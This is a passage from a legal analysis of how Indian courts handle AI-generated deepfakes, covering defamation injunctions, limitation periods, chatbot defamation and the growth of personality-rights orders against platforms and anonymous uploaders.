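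The standard became central in India after the dispute in *Bloomberg Television Production Services India v. Zee Entertainment Enterprises* (2024). On 1 March 2024 a Delhi trial judge ordered Bloomberg to take down an article about the broadcaster Zee, without hearing Bloomberg and with two paragraphs of reasoning. The High Court upheld the order two weeks later. Three judges of the Supreme Court of India, led by Chief Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, set both decisions aside but left Zee free to apply again.

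Chandrachud wrote that judges must not recite the three-part test "as a mantra" and must explain how the facts meet it. In defamation suits against journalists and media platforms, they should also follow the *Bonnard* standard and refuse an injunction, particularly an ex parte one, unless the plaintiff establishes that the material is "malicious" or "palpably false". To grant one before hearing the defendant, the judge must be satisfied that any defence would undoubtedly fail. The court also listed older factors for ex parte orders, including how long the plaintiff has known of the publication and whether the plaintiff has been candid with the judge.

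| | Ordinary three-part test | *Bonnard* standard |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff shows | An arguable case, a favourable balance of convenience and harm that money cannot repair | Those three things, and that the material is malicious or palpably false |
| If the defendant promises to prove truth | One factor among others | Usually enough to defeat the injunction |
| If the defendant is absent | The judge may act if a warning would do harm | The judge may act only if no defence could succeed |

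A deepfake ought to satisfy even the strict version. If the teacher never confessed, nobody can honestly promise to prove that she did, and the reason for protecting the speech disappears. But at an ex parte hearing, the judge has only the plaintiff's sworn word that the footage is fake. A politician secretly filmed taking cash has every reason to make the same claim, and the person who filmed him is not in court to produce the original recording. As real and fake footage become harder to tell apart, that claim gets easier to believe. A careful judge would ask for some evidence of fabrication, such as the original clip or a forensic report, and would bring the case back quickly so that the uploader could answer. The teacher probably could not produce either on the first day, which is a good reason to grant a short order rather than none.

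Whether the standard applies at all is also arguable, because the Supreme Court was writing about the press and most deepfakes come from anonymous accounts. Justice Prasad did apply it to anonymous accounts in Chadha's case. But he chose the six items for removal because they were explicit, "profane and vulgar", which does not make them false, and he did not discuss whether anyone would believe them. He said that until Parliament strictly regulates such content, judges must examine whether a use of AI has infringed a person's dignity. Dignity is a serious interest, but it gives uploaders much less guidance than falsity, which they can at least check before posting.

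*Delhi High Court orders removal of AAP's AI-generated posts* (Jha, 2026) reports that Justice Jain ruled for Rekha Gupta ex parte, without hearing the other side. The main defendant, a political party, had posted from its own accounts and could have appeared at short notice. As reported, the judge applied the ordinary three-part test and noted how fast such posts spread. He set the next hearing for 4 December, four weeks after the posts came down.

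Other judges have been slower to intervene. The satirist Sanjay Rajoura sued in May 2026 over what he called a campaign of false posts. Justice Vikas Mahajan issued summons and a notice on the injunction request but granted no interim relief (Upadhyay 2026, *Delhi High Court Issues Summons To Meta, Others*). A district court, however, ordered the AAP to remove videos about the BJP legislator Bansuri Swaraj after hearing her lawyers, according to Asianet Newsable.

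Interim orders can also last a long time. Chandrachud warned that an injunction before trial often amounts to a "death sentence" for the material. Naresh Kumar, then chief secretary of Delhi, sued the news site The Wire over an article it published about him in November 2023. RawLaw's *The Wire Linked Former Delhi Chief Secretary Naresh Kumar’s Son to Beneficiaries* reported that the High Court lifted a ban on future reporting but kept the article offline while the suit continues.

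### Why victims plead something else

Defamation does not cover fakes that leave a person's reputation unharmed, and this is the most common gap in its protection. A video in which an actor praises a phone she has never used is false, but it lowers nobody's opinion of her. A false endorsement can sometimes be defamatory because of what it implies. In 1931 the House of Lords let an amateur golfer, Cyril Tolley, sue over an advertisement that showed him with a chocolate bar, because readers might think that he had taken money and betrayed his amateur status. The same argument works for someone who appears to promote a fraudulent share tip. It would not help an actor who endorses phones for a living, whose real complaint is that she was not paid.

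The privacy right that the Supreme Court recognised in *Rajagopal* has no such gap, because it also covers an unauthorised life story "whether laudatory or otherwise". The legal scholar Aakanksha Kumar (2026), in *[Part II] The Road Not Taken (Down)*, treats that passage as the starting point for fake news about a person. She also lists defamation, malicious falsehood (a false statement made with malice that causes loss) and the identity offences in the IT Act as possible claims. In her view, a commercial right arises only when the fake also exploits the person's identity for gain.

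Plaintiffs have practical reasons to ignore that distinction. A personality-rights claim rests on lack of consent, so the defendant cannot defeat it by promising to prove the truth, and *Bonnard* does not apply. Kumar also notes that plaintiffs frame these suits as commercial disputes over intellectual property, which gets them a hearing within the week and lets them plead urgency to skip compulsory mediation. A politician could use the same route against a true story, so the choice of label also affects people other than the plaintiff.

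In 2026 some judges began to object to treating defamation as a matter of personality rights. Chadha originally asked for protection of his name, face, voice, "signature oratorical cadence" and vocabulary. Justice Prasad told Chadha's lawyers that the case did not concern personality rights. They dropped that claim and argued only defamation, and the judge disregarded four of the seven specific orders they had sought. In August, in a suit by the online tutor Alakh Pandey, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani listed libel among the things that fall outside personality rights, according to Kumar (2026), in *[Part I] The Road Not Taken (Down)*.

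He raised the question more generally nine days later in the Delhi High Court's *Aaradhya Bachchan v. Bollywood Time* (2026), a suit that a granddaughter of the film star Amitabh Bachchan filed in 2023. He asked whether fake news about a person violates any intellectual property right, and whether a court can conflate defamation with such rights. He granted no relief that day. If judges decide that the answer to both is no, as his questions seem to suggest, people whose complaint is really about reputation will have to meet the stricter test.

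### One year to sue, and where

Under the Limitation Act, 1963, a victim has one year from publication to sue for compensation for libel, even if she learns of the libel later. If a deepfake circulates for ten months before she finds out, she has two months left to sue.

Claimants have argued that the limitation period restarts each time someone new reads defamatory material online. The Delhi High Court rejected that argument in *Khawar Butt v. Asif Nazir Mir* (2013), a case about a Facebook post. It held that leaving a post up does not extend the period, but that republishing it to reach a different or larger audience gives the victim a fresh claim. A stranger who uploads a deepfake again in the second year can therefore be sued, while a claim against the person who made it may be too late.

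The deadline is harder to meet when the uploader is anonymous. When a plaintiff adds a new defendant, the Act generally treats the suit against that person as starting on the day they were added, unless the plaintiff left them out through an honest mistake. A plaintiff who takes fourteen months to learn the uploader's name may have to argue that naming a placeholder defendant earlier was enough to meet the deadline.

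Using a different procedure will not make a late claim succeed. In *S C Gupta vs Director General All India Radio* (2026), a businessman filed a writ petition, a procedure for challenging public authorities, in the Delhi High Court. He sought ₹10 crore (100 million rupees) over a statement an official made in an arbitration that ended in 2019. Justice Amit Mahajan refused the petition and gave delay as his first reason.

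The plaintiff usually has more choice about where to sue than when. The civil procedure code allows a defamation suit either where the defendant lives or where the wrong occurred, and an online video can do harm wherever people watch it. Many of these suits are filed in Delhi, where the High Court hears an ordinary civil suit from the start only if the claim exceeds ₹2 crore. Plaintiffs set the value of their own claims, and Kumar observes that celebrities often set theirs just above that threshold.

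A case from the teacher's own city may limit that choice. Bhupendra Singh, a BJP legislator and former minister in Madhya Pradesh, sued in the Delhi High Court over posts and videos that he said falsely linked him to murders and the illegal liquor trade. One defendant, Ravindra Jain, runs a YouTube channel in Bhopal. In May 2026 the High Court ordered the removal of specified posts and barred Jain and others from repeating the allegations. Jain asked the Supreme Court to move the case to Bhopal. *Supreme Court stays proceedings in BJP MLA Bhupendra Singh's suit* (Yadav, 2026) reports that Jain argued everyone and everything in the dispute was connected to Madhya Pradesh and that the High Court had ruled before hearing him.

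On 25 September Justices Vikram Nath and Sandeep Mehta stayed the Delhi proceedings and issued notice on his request. They have not decided where the case should be heard, and the dispute concerns ordinary allegations rather than AI fakes. But a small deepfake uploader who had to hire a lawyer 700 kilometres away could make the same complaint. The teacher does not face this problem, because the harm and the witnesses are both in Bhopal.

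### What a win is worth

Few suits over online posts end in damages. *Delhi HC orders X user to pay Rs 5 lakh* reports one that did, in which Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav ordered the user to pay the broadcaster TV Today for posts about the channel and its journalist Rajdeep Sardesai. The user had reacted to an interview that aired in 2020 and never produced evidence for what he wrote. In 2024 the Delhi High Court ordered Saket Gokhale, a member of Parliament, to pay ₹50 lakh to the former diplomat Lakshmi Puri for tweets about her finances.

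Neither case involved AI, and both had an identified defendant with something to lose. None of the suits over AI-made content described above has yet led to a reported award. The teacher's most likely uploader is a private person with modest means, so she might spend more on the suit than she could collect from him. An early removal order would help her more than damages, but to get one she needs a court to apply the strict test flexibly to her facts, and quickly.

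### When a chatbot makes the false statement

A chatbot can also defame the teacher by falsely telling a user that the teacher was convicted of bribery. No Indian court appears to have ruled on such a claim. The closest Indian case is the copyright suit that the news agency ANI filed against OpenAI in Delhi in 2024. In that suit, ANI also complained that ChatGPT attributed invented stories to it.

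A recent Calcutta High Court ruling would help a claimant. On 20 May 2026, Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur treated ChatGPT as an "originator" of content rather than an intermediary that carries other people's, according to Sourav's *ChatGPT Is ‘Originator’, Not ‘Intermediary’ Under IT Act* (2026). The judge did so in rejecting a request by the online marketplace IndiaMart, which alleged that ChatGPT deliberately left its links out of answers and asked the court to order OpenAI to include them. IndiaMart lost because it had no apparent right to visibility on a private AI platform, according to JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026). A company that originates a statement looks very much like its publisher, and it would struggle to claim the protection that the IT Act gives to intermediaries.

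The Calcutta ruling is interim and concerns search results, and it does not bind courts outside Calcutta's territory. A claimant would also face problems that a deepfake victim does not. If the teacher asks the chatbot about herself and nobody else sees the reply, there is no publication. She needs a parent or employer who received the same false answer, but chatbots often word their answers differently each time. OpenAI could argue that sensible users know chatbots make mistakes, though that argument is weaker when people use them to check facts.

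American claimants are already testing these points in court. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes a suit for more than $100 million by LTL LED, a Minnesota solar contractor that trades as Wolf River Electric. The company alleges that a Google tool falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it, and that customers then cancelled contracts. A class action over sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot Grok also pleads defamation, on the theory that the images gave a false impression of the women in them.

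## What are personality rights, and how have they been applied to AI fakes?

Personality rights let a person control how others use their name, face, voice and other traits the public recognises them by. No Indian statute mentions them. Verma compares them to borrowed clothes because claimants rely on laws Parliament passed for other purposes. A judge deciding whether a cloned voice or an invented love scene is unlawful therefore has no definition to apply and must work out which older claim the fake most resembles.

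### Where judges found the right

Personality rights were first grounded in privacy. Judges who side with celebrities regularly quote *Rajagopal*, the 1994 Supreme Court ruling that recognised a right to be let alone. It is an odd foundation for them because the publisher won. The Court stopped officials from blocking a Tamil magazine editor who wanted to print the life story of Auto Shankar, a murderer on death row. Kumar classes the Court's remarks about using a person's name or likeness as obiter, meaning they carry less authority than the ruling itself, because they were not needed to decide the dispute. The Court also exempted material based on public records and suggested that people who voluntarily enter a controversy may have less protection.

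In *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine Supreme Court judges agreed that privacy is a fundamental right. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul added in a separate opinion that people should be able to control the commercial use of their identity. That opinion is the closest the Supreme Court has come to describing a right against commercial imitation, though the case was about the government's powers.

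Delhi judges developed the commercial side of personality rights, called the right of publicity. In *ICC Development v. Arvee Enterprises* (2003), cricket's world governing body tried to stop an electronics dealer from offering World Cup tickets as prizes. The Delhi High Court refused, holding that the right of publicity grew out of privacy and can belong only to a human being, so the organiser of an event has none.

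Judges in AI cases cite *D.M. Entertainment v. Baby Gift House* (2010), a case about Daler Mehndi dolls, more than any other. Justice Bhat based the right on a person's freedom to permit or refuse the commercial use of their likeness. He drew on two American rulings, one for Muhammad Ali against a magazine that had printed a drawing of him nude, and one for Jacqueline Onassis against a fashion house that had hired a lookalike. Neither defendant had copied a real photograph of the plaintiff, so the precedents fit AI fakes fairly well.

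Titan, the company behind the Tanishq jewellery brand, paid Amitabh Bachchan and his wife Jaya to appear in an advertisement, and another jeweller put up an almost identical hoarding. In *Titan Industries v. Ramkumar Jewellers* (2012), the Delhi High Court held that a celebrity whom the public can identify does not have to prove that anyone was confused.

Passing off, which Warikoo also pleaded, does require deception. The claimant must show goodwill, a misrepresentation that misleads the public, and damage. Some celebrities also register their names or catchphrases as trade marks. Registration helps against someone selling T-shirts, but deepfakes often aren't used to sell anything.

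The closest Parliament has come to legislating on personality rights is the Copyright Act, 1957, which gives actors, singers and other performers rights in their performances. They can object when someone distorts a performance in a way that harms their reputation. But the Act defines a performance as something presented live, and a voice clone that sings a song Arijit Singh never sang copies his manner of singing, not any of his performances. Singers have a better argument about the recordings fed into the software than about the songs it produces, but record companies often own those recordings.

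| Claim | What the claimant must show | Which AI fakes may escape |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Use of a name or likeness, or exposure of private life, without consent | Those based on public records, or about a controversy the person chose to enter |
| Publicity | The public can identify the claimant, and the defendant gains commercially | Those that earn nobody any money |
| Passing off | Goodwill, misrepresentation and damage | Those that their makers clearly label as AI |
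| Registered trade mark | Use in trade of the registered mark or something close to it | Those that use only an unregistered face or voice |
| Performers' rights | Copying or harmful distortion of a real performance | Those that show a performance invented by software |

### What a claimant has to prove

Justice Bhat set out the test for violating the right of publicity in the Mehndi case. The public must be able to identify the claimant from what the defendant did, and the defendant must have used enough of the claimant's persona to show that they appropriated it. The wrong is the "unearned commercial gain" that follows. Someone who complains of a false endorsement must also prove that it probably misled consumers.

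Judges disagree about whether deception matters in other cases. *Titan* did not require it. In April 2023 Justice Amit Bansal, who later decided Warikoo's case, took a narrower view in *Digital Collectibles v. Galactus*, a dispute between two online gaming businesses over digital cards of cricketers. He held that the right of publicity is not absolute and tied it closely to passing off. When the actor Anil Kapoor sued five months later, his lawyers tried to distinguish that ruling by arguing that the cricket site had carried a disclaimer and would have had to close without the players' images. Justice Prathiba M. Singh recorded the argument in the Delhi High Court's *Anil Kapoor versus Simply Life India & Ors* (2023), but did not say whether she accepted it.

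The disagreement matters for AI films. If deception is essential, a studio can defend itself by announcing that its film is synthetic, as the makers of the Akira Nandan romance did. If it is not, the studio needs consent even if it labels the film as synthetic.

### Does the right survive death?

Soon after the Hindi film actor Sushant Singh Rajput died in June 2020, film-makers began work on films inspired by his life, and his father sued in the Delhi High Court to stop them. In July 2023, Justice C. Hari Shankar refused an injunction in *Krishna Kishore Singh v. Sarla A. Saraogi*, holding that the actor's rights to privacy, publicity and personality ended when he died, so his father could not inherit them. The Madras High Court had reached a similar conclusion about privacy when a niece of the late chief minister Jayalalithaa objected to films about her.

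On this view, heirs have no personality-rights claim against a company that builds an AI avatar of a dead star, and their other options are limited. Nyaaya (2025), a legal information site, points to section 14 of the Trade Marks Act, which lets the registrar ask for the family's consent to a mark that suggests a connection with someone who died within the past twenty years. But the section governs registration and does not stop anyone from making a video. Performers' rights last fifty years, so they can outlive the performer, but they cover only performances that really took place.

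Justice Hari Shankar also doubted that the law should give celebrities rights that other people lack. For about three years, judges in the AI cases paid little attention to this doubt.

### From cloned faces to cloned voices

Kapoor sued over familiar kinds of misuse, such as ringtones, key chains, face masks and a website that charged fees by falsely claiming he would appear as a motivational speaker. He also objected to AI videos that merged his face with those of actresses such as Katrina Kaif, and to fake pornography. He claimed rights in the Marathi slang word "jhakaas", roughly "fantastic", as he delivers it on screen. His lawyers cited American rulings in favour of the singer Bette Midler, whom Ford had imitated with a sound-alike, and the television presenter Vanna White, whom Samsung had evoked with a robot in a wig.

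On 20 September 2023 Justice Singh granted an ex parte injunction. She reasoned that endorsements are a major source of a celebrity's livelihood, and that fakes also damage privacy and the right to live with dignity. She also wanted to protect Kapoor's family and friends. She accepted that free speech covers news, satire and genuine criticism, but thought the protection ended where speech "results in tarnishment" of the person. Tarnishment is much easier to show than falsity, which a plaintiff must show to stop a publication in a defamation suit, and almost any unkind fake would qualify.

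A May 2024 case brought by another film actor, Jackie Shroff, extended these orders to chatbots. In *Jaikishan Kakubhai Saraf alias Jackie Shroff v. The Peppy Store*, Justice Sanjeev Narula of the Delhi High Court restrained the operator of an unlicensed AI chatbot that imitated Shroff, along with sellers of merchandise. But he declined to order the removal of a "Thug Life" compilation, a comic edit of Shroff's interviews, before hearing the person who made it. Judges in early cases rarely distinguished between defendants' uses of a celebrity in this way.

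Two months later, in Arijit Singh's case, Justice Chagla of the Bombay High Court held that a company violates a celebrity's rights by offering software that converts any voice into the celebrity's without permission. This extended liability to the tool's provider, which can therefore be liable before any user has made a recording. The reasoning is persuasive for a website that offers Singh's voice by name, but it is harder to apply to general software that copies any voice from a sample the user provides, since the developer may never have heard of the singer.

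### The 2025 wave

In September 2025 the actor Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and her husband, the actor Abhishek Bachchan, sued separately in Delhi. She complained of fraudulent companies that listed her as chairperson and chatbots that mimicked her, according to Supreme Today's *Personality Rights and Publicity Rights*. He sued The Bollywood Tee Shop and seventeen other defendants. KNA LLP's *The Price of Fame* describes AI-manipulated videos and photographs with forged signatures in his suit.

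Justice Tejas Karia protected Rai Bachchan on the theory that unauthorised use of a person's identity affects both their commercial interests and their privacy and dignity. In her husband's case, the court said that such use "directly impacts the economic interests as well as the dignity" of the person (quoted in LawStreet, 2025). A celebrity could now obtain protection from both kinds of harm by proving only one.

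By early October, the film-maker Karan Johar, the Telugu actor Nagarjuna and the spiritual teacher Ravi Shankar had also won injunctions, according to *Personality Rights and Bollywood* (Bhat, 2025). Later that month, the actor Hrithik Roshan won an order against Jammable, a website that let users create audio in his voice.

The actor R. Madhavan's case in December involved a kind of harm that merchandise cases had not raised. Hogan Lovells' *Ranganathan Madhavan v. G Filmz Studioz* reports that he obtained interim relief against AI-generated trailers and obscene morphed content. The trailers advertised supposed sequels such as *Kesari 3* and *Shaitaan 2*, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Delhi HC steps up protection of personality rights* (2026). Even a flattering fake trailer can harm an actor by leading producers and fans to believe he has accepted a role, because his professional value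 depends largely on which roles he chooses.

### A student with a "noticeable presence"

Akira Nandan had far less of a career to protect. By January 2026 he had made a cameo in one film, worked on the music for another and attracted about 90,400 subscribers to a YouTube channel of piano pieces. Much of his lawsuit, which included a family tree, concerned his relatives.

Justice Gedela (2026), in *Mr Akira Desai Alias Akira Nandan vs Sambhawaami Studios Llp & Ors*, called Nandan a prominent personality with a large fan following and presumed "at this stage" that he had a noticeable presence in entertainment. Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry, *Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors*, treats this as a ruling that non-celebrities can qualify for personality rights. The order doesn't go that far, since the judge relied on Nandan's fame, even if much of it came from his father.

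Another sentence in the order could help people who are not famous. Justice Gedela wrote that the decision to use AI to make a film with Nandan in the lead "itself is a testament to his distinctive image and persona". Taken literally, this means that anyone whom someone chooses to fake has a persona that deserves protection. The Bhopal schoolteacher could argue that the fabrication of her confession is itself evidence of such a persona. The reasoning is circular, because it infers the right from its violation, and a judge who heard a defence would probably want more.

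The order also covered much more than the film, which someone had made private on YouTube before the hearing. Nandan's list of offending links included clips of him farming with his father, walking beside a cheetah and appearing as a cartoon, one of them with 34 likes. It also included videos that paired him romantically with the daughter of another film star. The judge noted that one image showed him embracing a girl said to be fourteen. The same injunction covered all of this material, although a cartoon clip raises different legal questions from a fake romance with a child.

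### A businessman's reputation and an actor's gestures

In March 2026 the actor Sonakshi Sinha obtained an order from Justice Jyoti Singh against several AI platforms, according to the legal news site Verdictum. The lead defendant was Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. Defamation would have been a poor fit, because a chatbot that answers fans in a star's voice is more like an unlicensed performance than a false statement.

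Sanjiv Goenka's complaint was closer to defamation. He owns the Lucknow Super Giants, an Indian Premier League team, and most of the posts he complained about mocked him over its matches. In the Delhi High Court's *Dr Sanjiv Goenka versus Google LLC & Ors* (2026), Justice Gedela quoted Justice Bhat's passages on commercial gain and parody. He found that many of the posts were distasteful, showed Goenka in a poor light and appeared to spread fake news. He accepted that some looked like parody, but thought many infringed Goenka's rights, "particularly those, which are generated by AI".

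He relied on Goenka's reputation, his philanthropy and the size of his business group, without explaining who had gained commercially from the posts. If Goenka had pleaded only defamation, he might have had to show that the posts were malicious or palpably false. The remark about AI is also troubling, because a cartoonist who draws a team owner in a rage is making the same joke as someone who generates that picture with software.

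The Telugu film star Allu Arjun won a broader order in April 2026, the same month as Goenka. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Personality Rights in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that it covered voice-cloning tools, deepfakes and "fake calls" from the actor, as well as merchandise. The court also protected his dialogue, dance style and a hand movement he made famous in the *Pushpa* films. Protection against fake calls is easy to justify, because a cloned call from a star is an obvious means of fraud. Protecting the gesture is harder to justify, since it belongs at least partly to a character that other people wrote and filmed, and fans who copy it may be referring to *Pushpa* rather than to the actor.

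### How much authority do these orders have?

Nobody appears to have published a full count of interim and final rulings. Gujarat Samachar's survey in May 2026 named fifteen public figures who had taken personality rights claims to court, beginning with Anil Kapoor. Only one of them, the actor Arjun Kapoor, appears to have obtained a final decree since then. Thapliyal (2026) reported the decree in October in *Delhi High Court Decrees Arjun Kapoor's Personality Rights Suit*.

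Amitabh Bachchan, who was not on that list, obtained a decree soon afterwards, four years after his interim order of November 2022. *Delhi High Court Decrees Amitabh Bachchan's Personality Rights Suit Against Multiple Defendants* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that it bars the defendants from unauthorised commercial use of his name, image and voice. Rajat Sharma's permanent restraint is a third example.

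Even a final decree may not have decided a disputed question of law, because an Indian judge can decree a suit when the defendants agree to terms or never file a defence. Such a decree binds only the parties.

At the first hearings in five of these cases, no one spoke for a person accused of making or posting a fake. In Anil Kapoor's case, lawyers appeared for the government and for companies that handle internet domain names. In Goenka's and Nandan's cases, they appeared for Google and Meta. Seven companies sent lawyers when Roshan sued, including Amazon, eBay, Telegram and Flipkart, but the voice-cloning site Jammable did not. In the Delhi High Court's *Vivek Anand Oberoi versus Collector Bazar & Ors* (2026), no one appeared against the actor. The platforms have little reason to argue about what personality rights are, because they can simply comply.

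According to Kumar, Oberoi's own lawyer then withdrew for lack of instructions, and by August nobody was appearing for him either, although the court had appointed an independent lawyer to assist it. The injunction remained in force. Kumar argues that law made in this way is "merely unopposed" and should not be treated as settled.

Judges often describe the law on personality rights as settled. In the Delhi High Court's *Hrithik Roshan versus Ashok Kumar/John Doe & Ors* (2025), Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora called the right to an injunction "well settled", citing the Mehndi dolls, Anil Kapoor and Jackie Shroff cases. The last two were interim orders. Much of her injunction repeats the wording of Anil Kapoor's, including an awkward phrase that forbids misuse "either for monetary gains or otherwise" and then adds "for commercial purposes". In August 2026, Justice Jyoti Singh relied on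 the same three cases when she protected the actor Khushi Kapoor. *What's in a name?* (2025), a post on the Indian intellectual property law blog SpicyIP, compares these orders to a chain novel, in which each author continues the story from the previous chapter.

The Supreme Court said in 2009, in *State of Assam v. Barak Upatyaka D.U. Karmachari Sanstha*, that an interim order which does not conclusively decide an issue cannot be a precedent. Most of the AI rulings are orders of this kind, so they do not bind courts in later suits. They still carry some weight, because several judges in Delhi and Bombay have independently accepted that people have some right against commercial imitation, and no recent ruling denies it. The law is less certain in cases such as fakes that earn no money, people who are not famous, and material that is openly artificial.

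The Supreme Court may soon have to address those questions. On 27 July 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the makers of *Kala Hiran* to remove its teaser because it appeared to violate the actor Salman Khan's personality rights, according to the Free Press Journal. The producer, Amit Jani, appealed. Kumar (2026), in *[Part III] The Road Not Taken (Down)*, notes that the challenge was pending in September and seeks the Supreme Court's first direct ruling on personality rights.

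### Dignity and commerce

The best argument for a broad personality right is that a deepfake usually causes more than one kind of harm. The Quint, a news site, argues that AI changes the nature of the harm as well as its scale. A fake poster is a single picture, but an AI avatar can host endless live streams promoting products and ideas in a celebrity's name. The victim loses income, control over what they appear to endorse, and the ability to keep up with denials. If courts required a separate claim for each harm, the avatar would keep streaming while lawyers worked through the claims.

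The broad right also fills gaps in other laws. Criminal law and defamation offered little to Nandan or Singh. Without personality rights, both men would have had to rely on a strained reading of the Copyright Act or on privacy law, which few courts have used to award damages.

Critics accept most of this but object to merging the claims. Each claim has its own elements and defences, and a plaintiff who pleads them all under one name can use the easiest element of each. Aggarwal, in *The Many Faces of Personality Rights*, traces the confusion between constitutional rights and intellectual property to *Phoolan Devi v. Shekhar Kapoor* (1995). Phoolan Devi, a former bandit, sued over *Bandit Queen*, a film that depicted her rape, to protect her privacy and dignity rather than a brand.

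In Khushi Kapoor's case, the court accepted that she had goodwill and granted the injunction without finding that one defendant's Facebook page about her misled anyone or that its owner profited. The page had 567,000 followers, and her lawyers argued that so many people must have thought it was hers. Kumar replies that a follower count measures interest in a person, not beliefs about who runs the page. The page also announced that it would supply updates about her, and its last post dated from 2023. SpicyIP likewise objects that judges assume people who buy a T-shirt with an actor's face on it think the actor approved it.

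In *Part II*, an analysis of the Allu Arjun order, Kumar (2026) objects that the order puts fan activity, commercial merchandise and AI misuse in one category. This may weaken protection where people need it most. A platform that receives thousands of links, with a pornographic deepfake listed next to a fan mug, cannot tell from the list which are urgent.

Kumar's own solution is to separate commercial claims from dignity claims, and to refuse commercial remedies when only dignity is at stake. But sexual deepfakes mainly injure dignity. Their victims would still have a privacy claim, although they might have to bring it as an ordinary civil suit and lose the quick hearing that intellectual property cases receive. Privacy claims need not be slower in principle, but courts would have to hear them equally fast for the separation to be fair to these victims.

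Some Delhi judges began to distinguish between types of claim in August 2026. Justice Bhambhani limited the tutor Alakh Pandey's injunction to sexually vulgar portrayals, unlicensed commercial use and impersonation. A week later, the film actor Janhvi Kapoor asked him to act against 6,884 links. He made her lawyers sort them into categories and granted immediate relief against only the 552 that were plainly pornographic or grossly vulgar, according to Kumar (2026), in *[Part I] The Road Not Taken (Down)*. Hindustan Times' *From Amitabh Bachchan to Janhvi Kapoor* (2026) treats her suit as part of a shift towards a narrower approach.

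Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav gave the fullest reasoning on 29 October, in Kriti Sanon's suit over obscene AI images, impersonation accounts and chatbots. Srivastava, in *Delhi High Court protects personality rights of Kriti Sanon*, reports that he described personality rights as a bundle of separate claims: publicity, privacy, passing off, defamation, and rights under the trade mark and copyright statutes. He wrote that a judge must first ask which of these the defendant infringed, and cannot cover them all with one "omnibus injunction". Thapliyal (2026), in *Personality Rights Not A Single Cause Of Action*, highlights his further point that merely using someone's identity is not unlawful.

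Sanon still won. Justice Kaurav found that the material falsely suggested an association with her, invaded her privacy or offended her dignity, and he ordered platforms to remove the pages she had identified. He exempted news, commentary, parody and fan expression. The bundle therefore does little harm to a victim with a strong case.

Justice Kaurav also held that publicity and privacy are different rights, even though one grew out of the other. If publicity were only part of a fundamental right, he reasoned, a celebrity could not license it to an advertiser. Justice Hari Shankar's ruling on Rajput had treated publicity as a right that ends at death, as privacy does. But a right that its owner can license looks more like property, which usually passes to heirs. A star's family could now use Justice Kaurav's reasoning to reopen the question of whether the right survives death.

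Sanon's case could matter even more to people who aren't famous. Justice Kaurav wrote that personality rights belong to every individual, and that fame affects only the commercial value of an identity and the loss from its misuse. This contradicts Justice Chagla's requirement in Arijit Singh's case that a claimant be a celebrity. Under Justice Kaurav's approach, the Bhopal schoolteacher could plead privacy alongside defamation without claiming that her face has commercial value. But his order is also interim, and a judge in Bhopal does not have to follow either him or Justice Chagla.

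## What do courts order, and how does an order reach the uploader?

Indian judges disagree about what personality rights are, but their orders against fakes are similar. The plaintiff sues everybody who might be able to remove the material, wins a temporary order at the first hearing and waits for the platforms to take down the listed links. Identifying the uploaders takes longer, and a suit can end before that happens.

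### Nineteen defendants

The cricketer Abhishek Sharma's suit of July 2026 is typical. Justice Jyoti Singh's first order, in the Delhi High Court's *Abhishek Sharma versus Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), sets out what he alleged against each group of defendants. Seven were Facebook and Instagram accounts, one with more than a million followers, that had posted fabricated images or false claims about him. One account used AI images to invent events in his life. Others showed him in obscene or intimate scenes with the chief executive of the cricket franchise Sunrisers Hyderabad. A video that made false statements about him in on-screen text, which does not require AI, drew more than 270,000 views. Four sellers offered T-shirts, jerseys, photo frames and posters with his likeness, and an account on X had posted derogatory material.

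Sharma sued Amazon, Flipkart, Meta and X because they carried this material and could take it down. He also sued MeitY, the ministry that writes the IT Rules, and the Department of Telecommunications so that they could help carry out the court's orders. Plaintiffs rarely want anything else from the government. In the actor Vivek Oberoi's suit, the Delhi High Court (2026) waived the usual advance notice to the same two departments because he sought no substantive relief against them. If a fake has its own website, plaintiffs may also sue the domain registrar, which can suspend the address.

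The first defendant, Ashok Kumar, is a placeholder for an unknown person, which lets the plaintiff sue before knowing who is responsible. The Delhi High Court began making these "John Doe" orders in 2002, when a sports broadcaster wanted to stop unknown cable operators from showing the football World Cup without a licence.

### The first hearing

On 9 July, Justice Singh excused Sharma from mediation and from giving the government notice, registered the suit, issued summonses and granted the injunction. Lawyers for Amazon, Meta and X were in court because they had received the papers in advance. Nobody appeared for the accounts or the small sellers. The judge directed Sharma to serve the accounts through their social-media handles, the only address she had for them.

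The order devotes more than two of its fourteen pages to Sharma's batting records, awards and endorsements, and applies the three-part test for an injunction in two sentences. Kumar criticises personality-rights orders generally for devoting page after page to the plaintiff's fame. Justice Singh found that the documents showed false and obscene content, but she did not discuss any post individually.

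She then gave three directions that applied until the next hearing. The sellers had to stop selling merchandise with Sharma's name or likeness. The seven accounts and the unknown defendants had to stop exploiting his identity for commercial or personal gain, and stop publishing depictions that used his persona, including face swaps and deepfakes. A literal reading of the ban on depictions would stop a cricket fan page from posting an ordinary match photograph. The third direction gave Meta, Amazon, Flipkart and three of the sellers 36 hours to remove the links listed in an annexure. Judges commonly use 36 hours, the time the IT Rules gave platforms to obey court orders until the government shortened it in February 2026.

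Of the sixteen links in the annexure, fourteen are for merchandise and two are social-media posts. Most of the offending posts were already gone when the judge ruled. Prokerala's *Delhi HC to pass interim order protecting cricketer Abhishek Sharma's personality rights* (2026) reported that, according to Sharma's lawyer, platforms had removed several after complaints. Meta's lawyer promised to remove two more, while Amazon's lawyer wanted a court order first. The injunction did more against posters and T-shirts than against AI fakes because Meta was already taking the fakes down.

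Nobody at such a hearing has much reason to check the plaintiff's list. One of the T-shirt links that Justice Singh ordered a seller to remove names a different cricketer, Ishan Kishan, in its web address. That may be a harmless mistake, but a similar one in Oberoi's case affected someone's speech. X asked the court to exclude two posts from his injunction, arguing that they had nothing to do with him. Thyagarajan reports in *Vivek Oberoi evading proceedings after securing interim order in personality rights case* that Oberoi never replied, even after a warning that the judge would take his silence as consent, and that Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani excluded both posts. The correction took more than five months and happened only because a platform defended its user.

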